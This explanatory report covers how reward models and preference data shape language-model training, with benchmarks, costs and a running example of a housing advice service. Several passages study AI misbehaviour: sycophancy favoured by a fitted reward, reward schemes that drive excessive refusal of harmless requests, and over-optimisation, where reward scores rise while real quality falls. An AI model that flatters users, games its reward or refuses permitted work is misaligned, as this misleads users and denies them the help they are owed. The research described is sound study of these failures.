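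In a well-known result, labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This comparison doesn't isolate the reward model's effect, because InstructGPT had also had supervised fine-tuning, and GPT-3 had had neither kind of training. At equal size, labellers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given a good prompt, which two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for. Labellers rated plain GPT-3 lowest, followed by prompted GPT-3, the supervised model, and the model trained on the reward model's scores. The reward model therefore improved the ratings, but a good part of the improvement over GPT-3 was possible without it, by writing a prompt or collecting examples for fine-tuning.

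InstructGPT might also have learned only the tastes of the 40 contractors who supplied its training data. Ouyang and colleagues therefore hired other contractors who had supplied none, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original group. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had been trained on 72% of the time, and those of other labellers 70% of the time. However, the new contractors came from the same vendors, so these results give little evidence about the preferences of other groups, such as tenants with rent arrears.

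Meta's *Llama 2* (2023), a family of models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, used separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. A refusal can be safe but useless, and a single score hides this. Meta's main comparisons were with other developers' finished chat models, so they can't show how much of the result came from using separate reward models.

### One set of preferences, several training methods

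*RRC* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) comes much closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 examples, then trained it further in several ways, all based on the same 40,500 human comparisons in the HelpSteer3 dataset. Two versions learned from the comparisons directly, one through DPO and the other through SimPO, a related method that needs no reference model. The other versions used GRPO on 7,500 examples, with scores from either a scalar or a generative reward model.

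GRPO needs a numerical score for each answer, but a generative reward model naturally judges which of two answers is better. Developers usually use the probability that the reward model gives to its verdict as the score. But once the model has written out its reasoning, that probability tends to be close to 1, whether the better answer wins by a little or a lot. Wang, Zhu and colleagues count wins instead. In one version, the reward model compares every sampled answer with a few fixed "anchor" answers from the reference model, and the score is the number of anchors the answer beats. Optionally, the reward model repeats each comparison eight times, and the majority verdict is used.

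The results below are for a language model that reasons before it answers, with reward models of 8 billion parameters. AlpacaEval 2 and WildBench use an LLM judge to assess open-ended chat. MMLU-Redux tests knowledge and MATH-500 tests mathematics.

| Training after supervised fine-tuning | AlpacaEval 2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
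| DPO | 29.8 | 48.8 | 52.1 | 39.6 |
| SimPO | 31.2 | 50.3 | 54.7 | 40.4 |
| GRPO, scalar reward model | 33.2 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| GRPO, generative, verdict probability | 35.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| GRPO, generative, wins over anchors, eight votes | 41.3 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

Using a reward model did not always beat the simpler methods. The scalar reward model did better than SimPO on AlpacaEval 2 but slightly worse on WildBench, and a smaller scalar model, with 3 billion parameters, gave 30.5 on AlpacaEval 2, below SimPO. The large gain came from changing how verdicts were converted into scores.

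The comparison between the two kinds of reward model isn't entirely fair, because the generative models also learned from people's written explanations for each choice, while the scalar models did not. The winning method also needs much more computation, which would matter to an organisation with one rented machine. With eight sampled answers, eight anchors and eight votes, it needs 512 written comparisons for each question, where a scalar model needs eight scores.

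### What a judge's win rate can show

AlpacaEval's main metric is a win rate, the share of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge prefers the model's answer to a competitor's. This is a reasonable way to compare training methods, since the questions and the judge are the same for every model. With 805 questions, a win rate near 30% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the gap between DPO and SimPO in the table could easily be chance, but the 14-point gap between the first and last rows could not. Repeating the training would add more variation. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off one of their charts because they had no estimate of the largest source of variance, the randomness between training runs.

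A win rate also doesn't show how large an improvement is. A model might beat its predecessor 60% of the time because it is slightly better on every question, or because it is far better on one question in five and the same on the rest. The difference matters a lot for the advice service.

A win also doesn't show that an answer is correct. In the table, DPO gained 2.4 points on AlpacaEval 2 and lost 3.3 on the knowledge test. Judges also have biases, which careful researchers try to cancel out. Meta randomly swapped the order of the answers it showed to GPT-4, and *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study of rewards for refusing harmful requests, has its judge assess each pair in both orders. Even then, a judge may be poor at assessing the quality being measured. In the same study, gpt-4o-mini was right on only 27% to 37% of the refusal test items on which the study's own judge, Jev, was uncertain.

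If the advice service trains its model to give three-sentence answers, a general-purpose judge that rewards thoroughness may well score them lower, so successful training could reduce the model's win rate. The service would learn more by asking its staff to compare old and new answers to real questions, without telling them which model wrote which.

### Fixed pairs or fresh answers

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that passing preferences through a reward model can only lose information, and that sampling more answers from the policy adds none. DPO, which trains on the preferences directly, should therefore do at least as well, so it is slightly odd that a reward model helps at all.

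*Ultra-DPO* directly compares models trained with DPO and GRPO on HH-RLHF, a public set of comparisons. As the DPO model moved further from its starting point, it got steadily better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones in pairs it hadn't seen, but its own answers improved for a while and then got worse. The GRPO model's answers kept improving in step with the reward over the range tested. For small movements, however, DPO gained more than GRPO at the same KL divergence.

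This suggests that DPO suits an organisation that wants only a modest adjustment, as long as it stops training in time. Accuracy on held-out pairs was still rising as the answers got worse, so it can't be used to decide when to stop. Somebody has to generate answers during training and read them.

Whether staff should keep labelling new answers probably also depends on how much the model's behaviour has to change. Ziegler and colleagues compared reward models trained once, on the original model's output, with ones they retrained on new human choices during training. The two did equally well for happy and descriptive continuations, but new choices clearly helped for summaries, where GPT-2's behaviour had to change much more.

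Zhang found that a separate preference model explains much of the benefit of repeated DPO, but trained every policy from Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and used a reward model built on Mistral 7B in place of human judges. Using a reward model makes it practical to label thousands of new answers. But a fixed model is far more consistent than a team of advisers, so its preferences may be easier to learn from a limited set of pairs.

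### Steering one attribute

An organisation usually wants to change one or two of a model's behaviours and leave the rest alone. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in *From Constitutions to Control*. They turned Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave, into a rubric of 329 separately scored items. One item covers overstated certainty, for example. Excessively harsh and excessively soft feedback are separate items, so that a higher score always means more of one thing. The researchers used 89 of the items, fitted starting weights to an AI model's rankings, and then changed a few weights while keeping the others fixed.

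For each setting of the weights, they picked the highest-scoring answer to every prompt from a pool of candidates and fine-tuned the model on those answers. They did this with three open models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. The prompts, candidates and training procedure stayed the same, so any difference between the resulting models came from the weights.

One target was political lean, tested with 2,000 questions on 25 topics in US politics. An AI judge estimated whether liberals or conservatives would prefer each answer. Raising the weight on conservative argument and lowering the weight on liberal argument by the same amount moved all three models to the right, including on topics left out of training. The resulting range of political lean was comparable to the spread among existing open and closed models, and sometimes wider. The models' harmfulness hardly changed.

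Increasing the weight on fulfilling requests, however, made the answers both more helpful and more harmful. The researchers could choose the balance but could not increase helpfulness without increasing harm. This trade-off probably has little to do with the method, since some requests are harmful and a model that fulfils more requests will fulfil more of those.

Gaebler and colleagues also looked for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever opinion the user expresses. A grader can't detect this from one answer, since the model might have given the same view without seeing the user's opinion. So they removed the opinion from the prompt, generated new answers and checked whether the substance changed. They found that their fitted reward favoured sycophancy, a problem that might have gone unnoticed in a service with a single-score reward model. Penalising sycophancy made the trained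 models much less sensitive to users' opinions, again including on topics they hadn't been trained on.

The weights in these experiments reliably set the direction of change, but a developer can't tell from them how large the change will be. Getting a given amount of change requires training at several settings and measuring the results. The method used here only chose among existing answers. Reinforcement learning searches much harder for high scores, so I expect the same weights would cause larger side effects there, although these experiments didn't test that.

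Refusals respond strongly to the reward, which makes them easy to get wrong. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* sets out the arithmetic in unusual detail. One of the reward schemes in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a model 3 points for refusing a risky request and takes away 3 for answering it. On a harmless request, answering earns 1.5 points and refusing costs 1.5. Suppose the model can't tell which kind it has, and the chance that the request is risky is p. Refusing then has the higher expected reward if

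> 3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

which is true whenever p is above one third. The best policy under this scheme therefore turns away requests that are more likely than not to be harmless. For requests labelled ambiguous, the scheme pays 2 points for refusing and 0.5 for answering, so refusing always wins. A second scheme leaves the one-third threshold almost where it was but changes the ambiguous case to −0.2 for refusing and 0.5 for answering, which removes that particular incentive. Someone designing rewards for the advice service could do this sum in five minutes, and should do it before paying for any training.

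The right weight for each part of the reward is harder to determine. *When Reasoning Is Not Enough* (2026) describes training a model to ask clarifying questions about risky combinations of images and text. When the weight on safety was about equal to the penalty for refusing harmless requests, the model swung between refusing too much and complying with unsafe requests. The developers eventually made safety dominate, with a smaller penalty for needless refusals. They also found that a reward they had borrowed for short conversations discouraged the model from asking questions in the cases where it needed to. An advice service that rewards brevity could easily have the same problem.

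Removing a term from the reward can change behaviour as much as adding one. *SafeSearch* (2025) trained a search assistant based on Qwen 2.5 7B with rewards for safety and helpfulness. The assistant refused less than 15% of 300 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, while a version trained without the helpfulness reward refused more than twice as often. At least one of the recorded refusals was arguably a good answer, because the assistant had offered a safer alternative, so the refusal rate depends partly on how refusal is defined.

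The trade-off between refusing too much and too little isn't completely fixed. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) rewards a model for exploring harmful lines of thought in its reasoning and, separately, for giving a safe final answer. The resulting model, with 1.5 billion parameters, had the lowest rate of needless refusals among a wide range of models, with no loss of safety. Its developers achieved this by changing what they rewarded, whereas adjusting the weights on the rewards would only have reduced one kind of error by increasing the other.

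### Skills and facts the model lacks

Tone, political lean and refusals are easy to change because the starting model can already produce both kinds of answer. Format is similar. *RL-Struct* (Hu and Wu, 2025) used GRPO to train a model to output JSON, a strict format that other software can read, and reached 89.7% structural accuracy. The model learned the syntax before it got the content right.

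Results vary much more when the starting model is bad at the task. Microsoft's *When Does RL Actually Help Fine-Tuning?*, published in August 2026, examines what GRPO adds after supervised fine-tuning on structured-output tasks of controlled difficulty. Microsoft found that GRPO doesn't necessarily bring the biggest gains where the fine-tuned model still makes the most mistakes, because room for improvement isn't enough by itself.

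A likely explanation comes from work on mathematics. In *Learning to Solve Hard Problems in RL for LLMs*, Noukhovitch (2026) followed Olmo 3 7B through reinforcement learning on mathematics and tracked 30 competition problems separately. The average score rose, but nearly all of the rise came from problems the model could sometimes solve at the start. Most of the problems it had failed on all 32 initial attempts were still at zero out of 32 at the end. A model trained with GRPO can learn nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong.

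*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* reaches a compatible conclusion using artificial reasoning tasks, which let the researchers control exactly what each model had seen. Reinforcement learning produced new ability, meaning that at least one of 128 attempts succeeded where none had before, but only on tasks at the edge of what the model could do. So it can extend a model's abilities gradually, with well-chosen training tasks.

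Reinforcement learning sometimes adds nothing. *A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model* (2026) tests GRPO on a small agent that operates web pages and had already learned its tasks from examples. Changing the schedule, group size and model size made no difference. The agent did better when it always took its most probable action than when it sampled, and GRPO can only improve the sampled behaviour. In a pilot on tasks where reinforcement learning had not helped, expert examples raised the untrained model's score by 30 points.

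*Scalpel vs. Hammer* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning on examples with GRPO under closely matched conditions. It finds that supervised fine-tuning improves performance more on the subject of the training but damages it elsewhere, while GRPO produces smaller gains. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of such training, argues that imitation can teach anything somebody can demonstrate but cannot teach what people can only judge.

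Nearly all of these experiments are tiny by commercial standards. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) mentions Beam, a model that Reflection trained by reinforcement learning on more than 100 million sampled answers. Training at that scale may produce abilities that a short run can't. But an organisation adjusting a downloaded model will be working at a small scale, similar to that of the published experiments.

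Facts are the clearest limit. In the RRC table, the knowledge score stayed between 51 and 57 whatever the reward, and four of the five methods lowered it. (Mathematics did improve with the best reward, by almost 10 points, perhaps because careful working is a habit that a reward can encourage.)

A reward can still affect what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Ouyang and colleagues prompted models to reply "I have no comment" when they weren't certain. The reward-trained models, called InstructGPT, tended to follow this instruction, and erred towards uninformative answers rather than false ones. Plain GPT-3 did worse with the same prompt. But caution can go too far. InstructGPT also sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions, and the advice service would need to check for that every time it raised the reward for caution.

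## Preference data and tests of reward models before use

Before an organisation pays to train a language model on a reward model's scores, it needs preference comparisons to build the reward model and a way to tell whether the scores are any good.

### Staff, users and paid annotators

The advice service's own staff are the obvious source of preference data. Ziegler and colleagues needed 5,000 choices to change the tone of GPT-2's writing. At two minutes each, those would take about 170 hours, or roughly a month of one adviser's time. Staff know the work, and they can compare answers from the model the service plans to train. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, considers the choice of model important, because models write differently and comparisons hold up better in training when the answers come from a model closely related to the one being trained. He also mentions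 a question, inspired by John Schulman, about whether the person who wrote a prompt should also choose the better answer. Someone who asks a leading question may prefer the answer that agrees with her.

Users can supply comparisons too. Some chat products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, and many more have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Collecting this feedback costs very little, but a tenant can judge whether an answer was clear much more easily than whether it stated the benefit rules correctly.

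Lambert estimates that a smaller contract with a data vendor for human comparisons costs about $500,000. It might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer can expect to discard much of the early batches. Vendors favour large or well-known customers, and Lambert says some have delivered what they promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Many new teams use labels from AI models or a ready-made reward model instead of human data.

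Public datasets are free, and one of the largest with human labels is Nvidia's HelpSteer3-Preference (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which supplied the comparisons in the RRC experiments. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions compared pairs of answers from 17 language models, with three to five people judging each pair independently. Annotators needed a relevant degree for the science questions and experience as software engineers for the code. They graded each pair on a six-point scale, from the first answer being "much better" to the second being "much better", and gave a reason in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not ask a language model. The dataset contains 40,476 comparisons. At Lambert's price of one to ten dollars for a human judgement, three judgements on each would cost about $120,000 to $1.2 million.

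Wang, Zeng and colleagues found very high agreement between annotators, but they measured it after cleaning the data. The weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.89, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. They had kept only the three judgements on each pair that agreed best, and dropped the pair if even those were more than two grades apart. Some of the discarded judgements were surely careless. Others may have reflected real differences in what people want, like those over the Pell Grant, and an advice service might particularly want to see them.

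A general dataset also contains few questions about housing benefit. It can teach a reward model what a decent answer looks like, but not when this service wants to refer a tenant to an adviser. The service would probably do best to start from public data and add a few thousand comparisons of its own.

### Learning from real conversations

In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the opinions that users reveal, without being asked, when they reply to a chatbot's answer. The replies came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with language models. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and only 1% were positive.

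The researchers had an open model, gpt-oss-120b, sort the follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and choose the neutral level for unclear cases. They counted a relevant follow-up question as mildly positive. They also moved about 12,000 neutral cases into the positive group because the user had praised an answer on the same topic within two turns. After discarding the remaining neutral cases, they had 186,000 answers, each with a grade from 1 to 4.

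These are grades for single answers, so the usual Bradley-Terry training on pairs doesn't apply. Instead, the reward model estimates three probabilities, that the grade is above 1, above 2 and above 3, and the score is 1 plus their sum. For probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. These scores are more comparable across questions than scores learned from pairs, which would be useful to an advice service that wants a single cut-off for sending answers to staff. In a test on 948 real conversations, they also separated satisfied from dissatisfied users better than conventional reward models did.

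The 8-billion-parameter version scored 86.0 on RewardBench, well below the best conventional models at about 95. But on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can ignore attractive style and pick the correct answer, it scored 69.7, compared with 62.8 for the best of the eight conventional models tested. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users complain about long, wrong answers. Reactions from ten times as many users also gave better reward models when the amount of data was held fixed.

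They then used the model for online DPO on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The average over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6, compared with 60.4 when they used ArmoRM, the reward model with 19 ratings that Wang, Xiong and colleagues built. They did not try reinforcement learning, which they considered too expensive and hard to stabilise.

Learning from customers' reactions is risky because users often complain when a model rightly refuses a request. The researchers corrected 572 labels where this had happened, about 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the 4-billion-parameter reward model's accuracy on prompts that call for a refusal fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Users may react the same way to correct answers they don't like, such as a tenant who is told that she does have to repay the council.

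### Labels from other models

Cheap labels from AI models make much larger datasets possible. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million public preference pairs and selected 26 million of them in two stages.

In the first stage, people checked a modest number of pairs carefully, and language models labelled many more. The team trained a reward model on the AI labels and tested it against the human ones. For each human-checked pair, the team then retrieved similar unlabelled pairs, with more for those where the reward model had done badly. If it picked the wrong answer, they retrieved eight. If it picked the right one with probability p, they retrieved 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, so a probability of 0.6 led to four more pairs and 0.95 to only one. Several language models labelled the new pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples.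 After eight rounds the team had about a million pairs.

The second stage involved no manual checking. The best reward model from the first stage and another trained only on human-checked pairs helped filter tens of millions of further pairs, and language models relabelled some of the rest.

The resulting reward models are small and score very well. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, averages 70.9 over seven benchmarks, close to the 71.2 of the company's earlier 27-billion-parameter model. Liu and colleagues attribute the gains to careful data selection as well as quantity. The human-labelled share relies less purely on human judgment than HelpSteer3-Preference does, because annotators could consult language models as long as they made the final decision themselves.

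An advice service could copy the loop on a small scale, without needing 26 million pairs. Advisers would check a few hundred pairs, a language model would use those as examples to label several thousand more, and the advisers would spend their remaining time on the kinds of question that the reward model gets wrong. The AI labels would have their own biases. Wang, Zeng and colleagues note that GPT-4, which labelled several popular datasets, tends to favour its own answers. They also note that OpenAI's terms may restrict commercial use of GPT-4's labels.

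### Accuracy on held-out pairs and RewardBench 2

The basic test of a reward model is to set some pairs aside before training and later count how often the preferred answer gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%, and disagreement among annotators keeps the maximum well below 100%. The advice service should set aside whole questions, with all their pairs, rather than single pairs. Otherwise the reward model will have been trained on other answers to the same questions, and the test will overstate its accuracy.

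Public benchmarks can be used to compare reward models from different developers, but the original RewardBench is largely no longer useful for this. Leading models score above 95%, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues found that its data contains accidental clues to the preferred answer. In the mathematics questions, for example, the preferred answers put the result in a box and the rejected ones put it after a heading, so a reward model could score well by recognising the layout. Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably come with better results on seven newer benchmarks.

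*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder replacement for RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions from real users, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. The six parts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding the letter "u"), mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and ties.

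The part on ties uses questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. A good reward model scores every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers should be wider than the gaps among the right ones. If it scored "red" far above the other colours, training would push a language model towards always giving that answer.

Reward models typically score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The highest-scoring model in the published table, a Skywork-Reward-V2 model with 8 billion parameters, averages 84.1 but scores only 66.3 on following precise instructions. Researchers still use the benchmark. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses it without the Ties subset.

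### Does accuracy predict results?

A reward model's accuracy is a good guide to how well it will work in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used Tülu 3 8B, after supervised fine-tuning, to generate 16 answers to each prompt from seven standard tests, and used each of 113 reward models to choose among them. The reward models' scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of their choices. The researchers picked a fairly weak language model because stronger ones got so many of the 16 answers right that the choice hardly mattered. A better reward model therefore probably helps less when an organisation has a strong language model and easy questions.

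For reinforcement learning, accuracy predicts much less. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among top models, a higher score on the first RewardBench was associated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues used PPO to train the same Tülu model with 17 different reward models. Before this training, the Tülu model averaged 54.1 over nine tests. Six of the 17 runs show the pattern. The two columns of results cover different sets of tests, so numbers can be compared only within a column.

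| Reward model built on | Preference pairs | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Tülu, labels reversed | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tülu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

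A very poor reward model did severe damage in PPO, but above a score of about 50, further accuracy made no difference. Surprisingly, the reward model in the last row was the most accurate of the 17 and the best at choosing among finished answers, yet training on its scores achieved almost nothing. It differs from the policy only in its later training, since Tülu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both come from the same Llama base model. The fifth row shows a smaller loss when the reward model's training questions differed from those used for PPO.

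Malik and colleagues conclude that developers should apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own language model rather than simply download that reward model. They did not test reward models from entirely unrelated families, because these split text into different tokens, which makes PPO awkward to set up.

Other experiments suggest that a mismatch doesn't always ruin training. The WildReward models are built on Qwen3, and they clearly improved a Llama model. Online DPO may be less affected by a mismatch, since it uses only the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight answers and ignores how far apart their scores are. A host that wants to use a downloaded reward model from another family would do well to try it in a short training run first.

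In *Lecture 8*, Lambert calls a reward model's accuracy "a proxy for a proxy" because the benchmark is only an indirect measure of how well training with the reward model will go.

### Accurate scores that teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for some of these results. Accuracy depends only on the order of a reward model's scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are for the answers the policy gives. If the reward model scores nearly all of those answers alike, training gets little signal, even if the order is perfect.

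Suppose again that the service's model gives answers A, B and C to the housing question with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and that their true quality is 0, 0.5 and 1. The first reward model ranks the answers correctly but gives them nearly equal scores. The second wrongly ranks B above C.

| | First reward model | Second reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Scores for A, B and C | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 | 0, 1, 0.8 |
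| Pairs in the right order | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Variance of the scores | 0.000045 | 0.22 |
| Average true quality before the update | 0.2500 | 0.2500 |
| Average true quality after one update | 0.2507 | 0.3021 |

The last row assumes a simplified policy with one adjustable number per answer and a single exact gradient step of size 1, with no KL penalty. In that step, the less accurate reward model produces about 77 times as much improvement as the first. With enough training, though, the policy would settle on B and almost stop giving C, leaving the average true quality at about 0.5, while the first reward model would very slowly bring that average close to 1.

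Multiplying the first model's scores by 50 would fix this example, so Razin and colleagues put their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model can still have low variance after this rescaling if it uses most of its range on answers the policy rarely gives. For instance, it might score gibberish far below English but give all fluent answers nearly the same score. Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for GRPO, even though GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

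They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times as long. They also prove that the best reward model can differ between starting policies, because a reward model may separate one policy's usual answers well and another's badly.

Their experiments used Pythia 2.8B as the policy and treated ArmoRM's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of answers from the policy and from elsewhere, and made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores into a narrower range without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate, but the true reward rose significantly more slowly with it than with less accurate models.

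After one pass through the training questions, the variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward, while accuracy on outside answers had a correlation of −0.51. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of which the researchers had made to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is harmful. In longer runs, the less accurate reward models stopped helping sooner, and the true reward sometimes fell (over-optimisation).

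None of this matters for best-of-n, where only the order of the scores counts and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. Before training, the advice service can check whether progress is likely to be slow by drawing ten answers to each of a hundred real questions from its own model and scoring them all. If the scores for each question are nearly equal compared with the reward model's usual range, training will probably be slow, and the service can have staff compare more of the model's own answers. In the experiments, the reward model trained only on the policy's answers had twice the variance of the one trained only on answers from elsewhere.

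### Values inherited from the base model

A reward model starts as a language model and keeps some of that model's leanings after training on preferences. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The study used 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst.

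To interpret the scores, they used word lists that psychologists had already validated. One list covers agency, meaning individual goals and achievement, with words such as "success" and "freedom", and another covers communion, meaning relationships with others, with words such as "love" and "friends". For the positive questions, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for the negative questions, as it should if the rankings reflect values and not just familiar vocabulary.

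The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were 0.40 to 0.43, which statisticians usually call small to medium and Christian and colleagues call medium. With two bell-shaped distributions, a d of 0.4 means that a random draw from the higher one beats a random draw from the lower one about 61% of the time. The difference is easier to see at the top of the rankings, where the ten highest-scoring tokens included, on average, five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, but 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based ones. In an earlier study of two reward models by the same developer, trained on the same preferences, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to versions of "Love" and the Llama-based model to versions of "Freedom".

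Christian and colleagues found the same difference in the answer probabilities of the original language models, before any post-training. They then trained their own reward models on Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training but then persisted. When they varied the amount of data, they needed roughly 100,000 pairs to remove most of the gap. Reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another team's reward models had a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, though their training method deliberately preserved parts of the original model.

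These tests mostly covered one-word answers to odd questions. The researchers did not train a language model on the scores, so the size of the effect on an assistant's behaviour is unknown. It may be small for questions about office hours and larger when a tenant asks whether to fight the council or turn to her family for help.

For a host, a downloaded reward model reflects the preferences of at least two groups, the annotators and the people who wrote its base model's training text. These results suggest that a few thousand comparisons by the host's own staff are far too few to remove the second group's influence. The host could at least score its held-out pairs with two reward models built on different base models, and have staff read the pairs where the two models' rankings differ.

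This also complicates the advice to match the reward model to the policy. A reward model built on the same base model as the policy will probably share its biases, so training won't correct them. The KL penalty also discourages the policy from moving away from those biases.

### Reading and editing what a reward model has learned

Developers can read a reward model by scoring every possible word, or they can build readable parts into it. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, gave ten language models four extra inputs for each answer: its length, whether it was a refusal, how toxic it was and how closely it matched the question. On the HH-RLHF comparisons, the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, rose from below 0.74 to as much as 0.84. Staff can check how much each of the four inputs contributes to a score, but the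 rest of the model is still as hard to read.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?* (2025), Movva and colleagues look for features in comparisons that people have already marked, and describe those features in words. The advice service could use this method before training to find out, for example, that its staff nearly always chose the shorter answer.

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) lets people correct the inferences drawn from their choices. A program prompts a language model for reasons to choose either option in many sample pairs, and condenses the reasons into 10 or 15 named dimensions. For answers by language models, these include conciseness, structure and emotional resonance. The language model then compares options on each dimension, and the program finds the matching direction in an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers that represents a text. After each choice,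 the person sees what the program has inferred and can change it. An adviser who preferred the short answer B on housing benefit might see "likes concise answers" and "likes referrals to a person", and delete the first.

The researchers tested this on 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, with each person making 20 choices. The preference model was better at predicting choices it hadn't been given when it was restricted to the named dimensions than when it was restricted to the same number of random ones, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 for films. Letting people keep or delete inferences added another 4.5 points for dilemmas and nothing for films. Letting them regrade each inference on a five-level scale instead added 2.3 points for dilemmas and 2.6 for films. Corrections helped most when the program had been given only a few choices.

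This is not yet an editable reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues modelled individual people's tastes but did not use the results to train a language model. Their only test of the method on language models' answers had no human participants, and in that test the 15 dimensions captured 6% of the variation between answers, compared with about 15% for dilemmas and films.

People also preferred the edited summaries of their film tastes even when deleting inferences had not improved the predictions. If advisers feel that a reward model they have edited now reflects their preferences, the service should still check it on the held-out pairs.

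## Experiments on side effects and over-optimisation

A reward model that does well on held-out pairs can still fail when it is used to train a language model, because training moves the language model towards answers unlike any in those pairs. The result is over-optimisation, in which scores rise as answers get worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

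### A reward model in place of people

Tracking over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, because they have to judge new answers at every stage of every run. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this by treating the scores of a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters as the truth. They used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised a language model against each of these smaller reward models, by PPO or by best-of-n, and scored the results with the gold model.

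The gold score rose and then fell, while the small reward model's own score went on rising. Gao and colleagues fitted a curve for each method, where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model:

> best-of-n: gold gain = d × (a − b × d)
>
> reinforcement learning: gold gain = d × (a − b × ln d)

The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes the damage that builds up later. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held when they tested them up to n = 60,000.

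As an example of the reinforcement learning curve, if a is 1 and b is 0.4, the gain peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), which is 4.48, or a KL of about 20. The second row of gains below is for a slightly better reward model, with b at 0.35. Gains are measured in standard deviations of the gold score.

| KL from the starting model | 5 | 10 | 20 | 35 | 60 | 100 | 148 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gain, b = 0.4 | 1.52 | 1.71 | 1.79 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 0.79 | 0.01 |
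| Gold gain, b = 0.35 | 1.61 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.24 | 2.20 | 1.94 | 1.53 |

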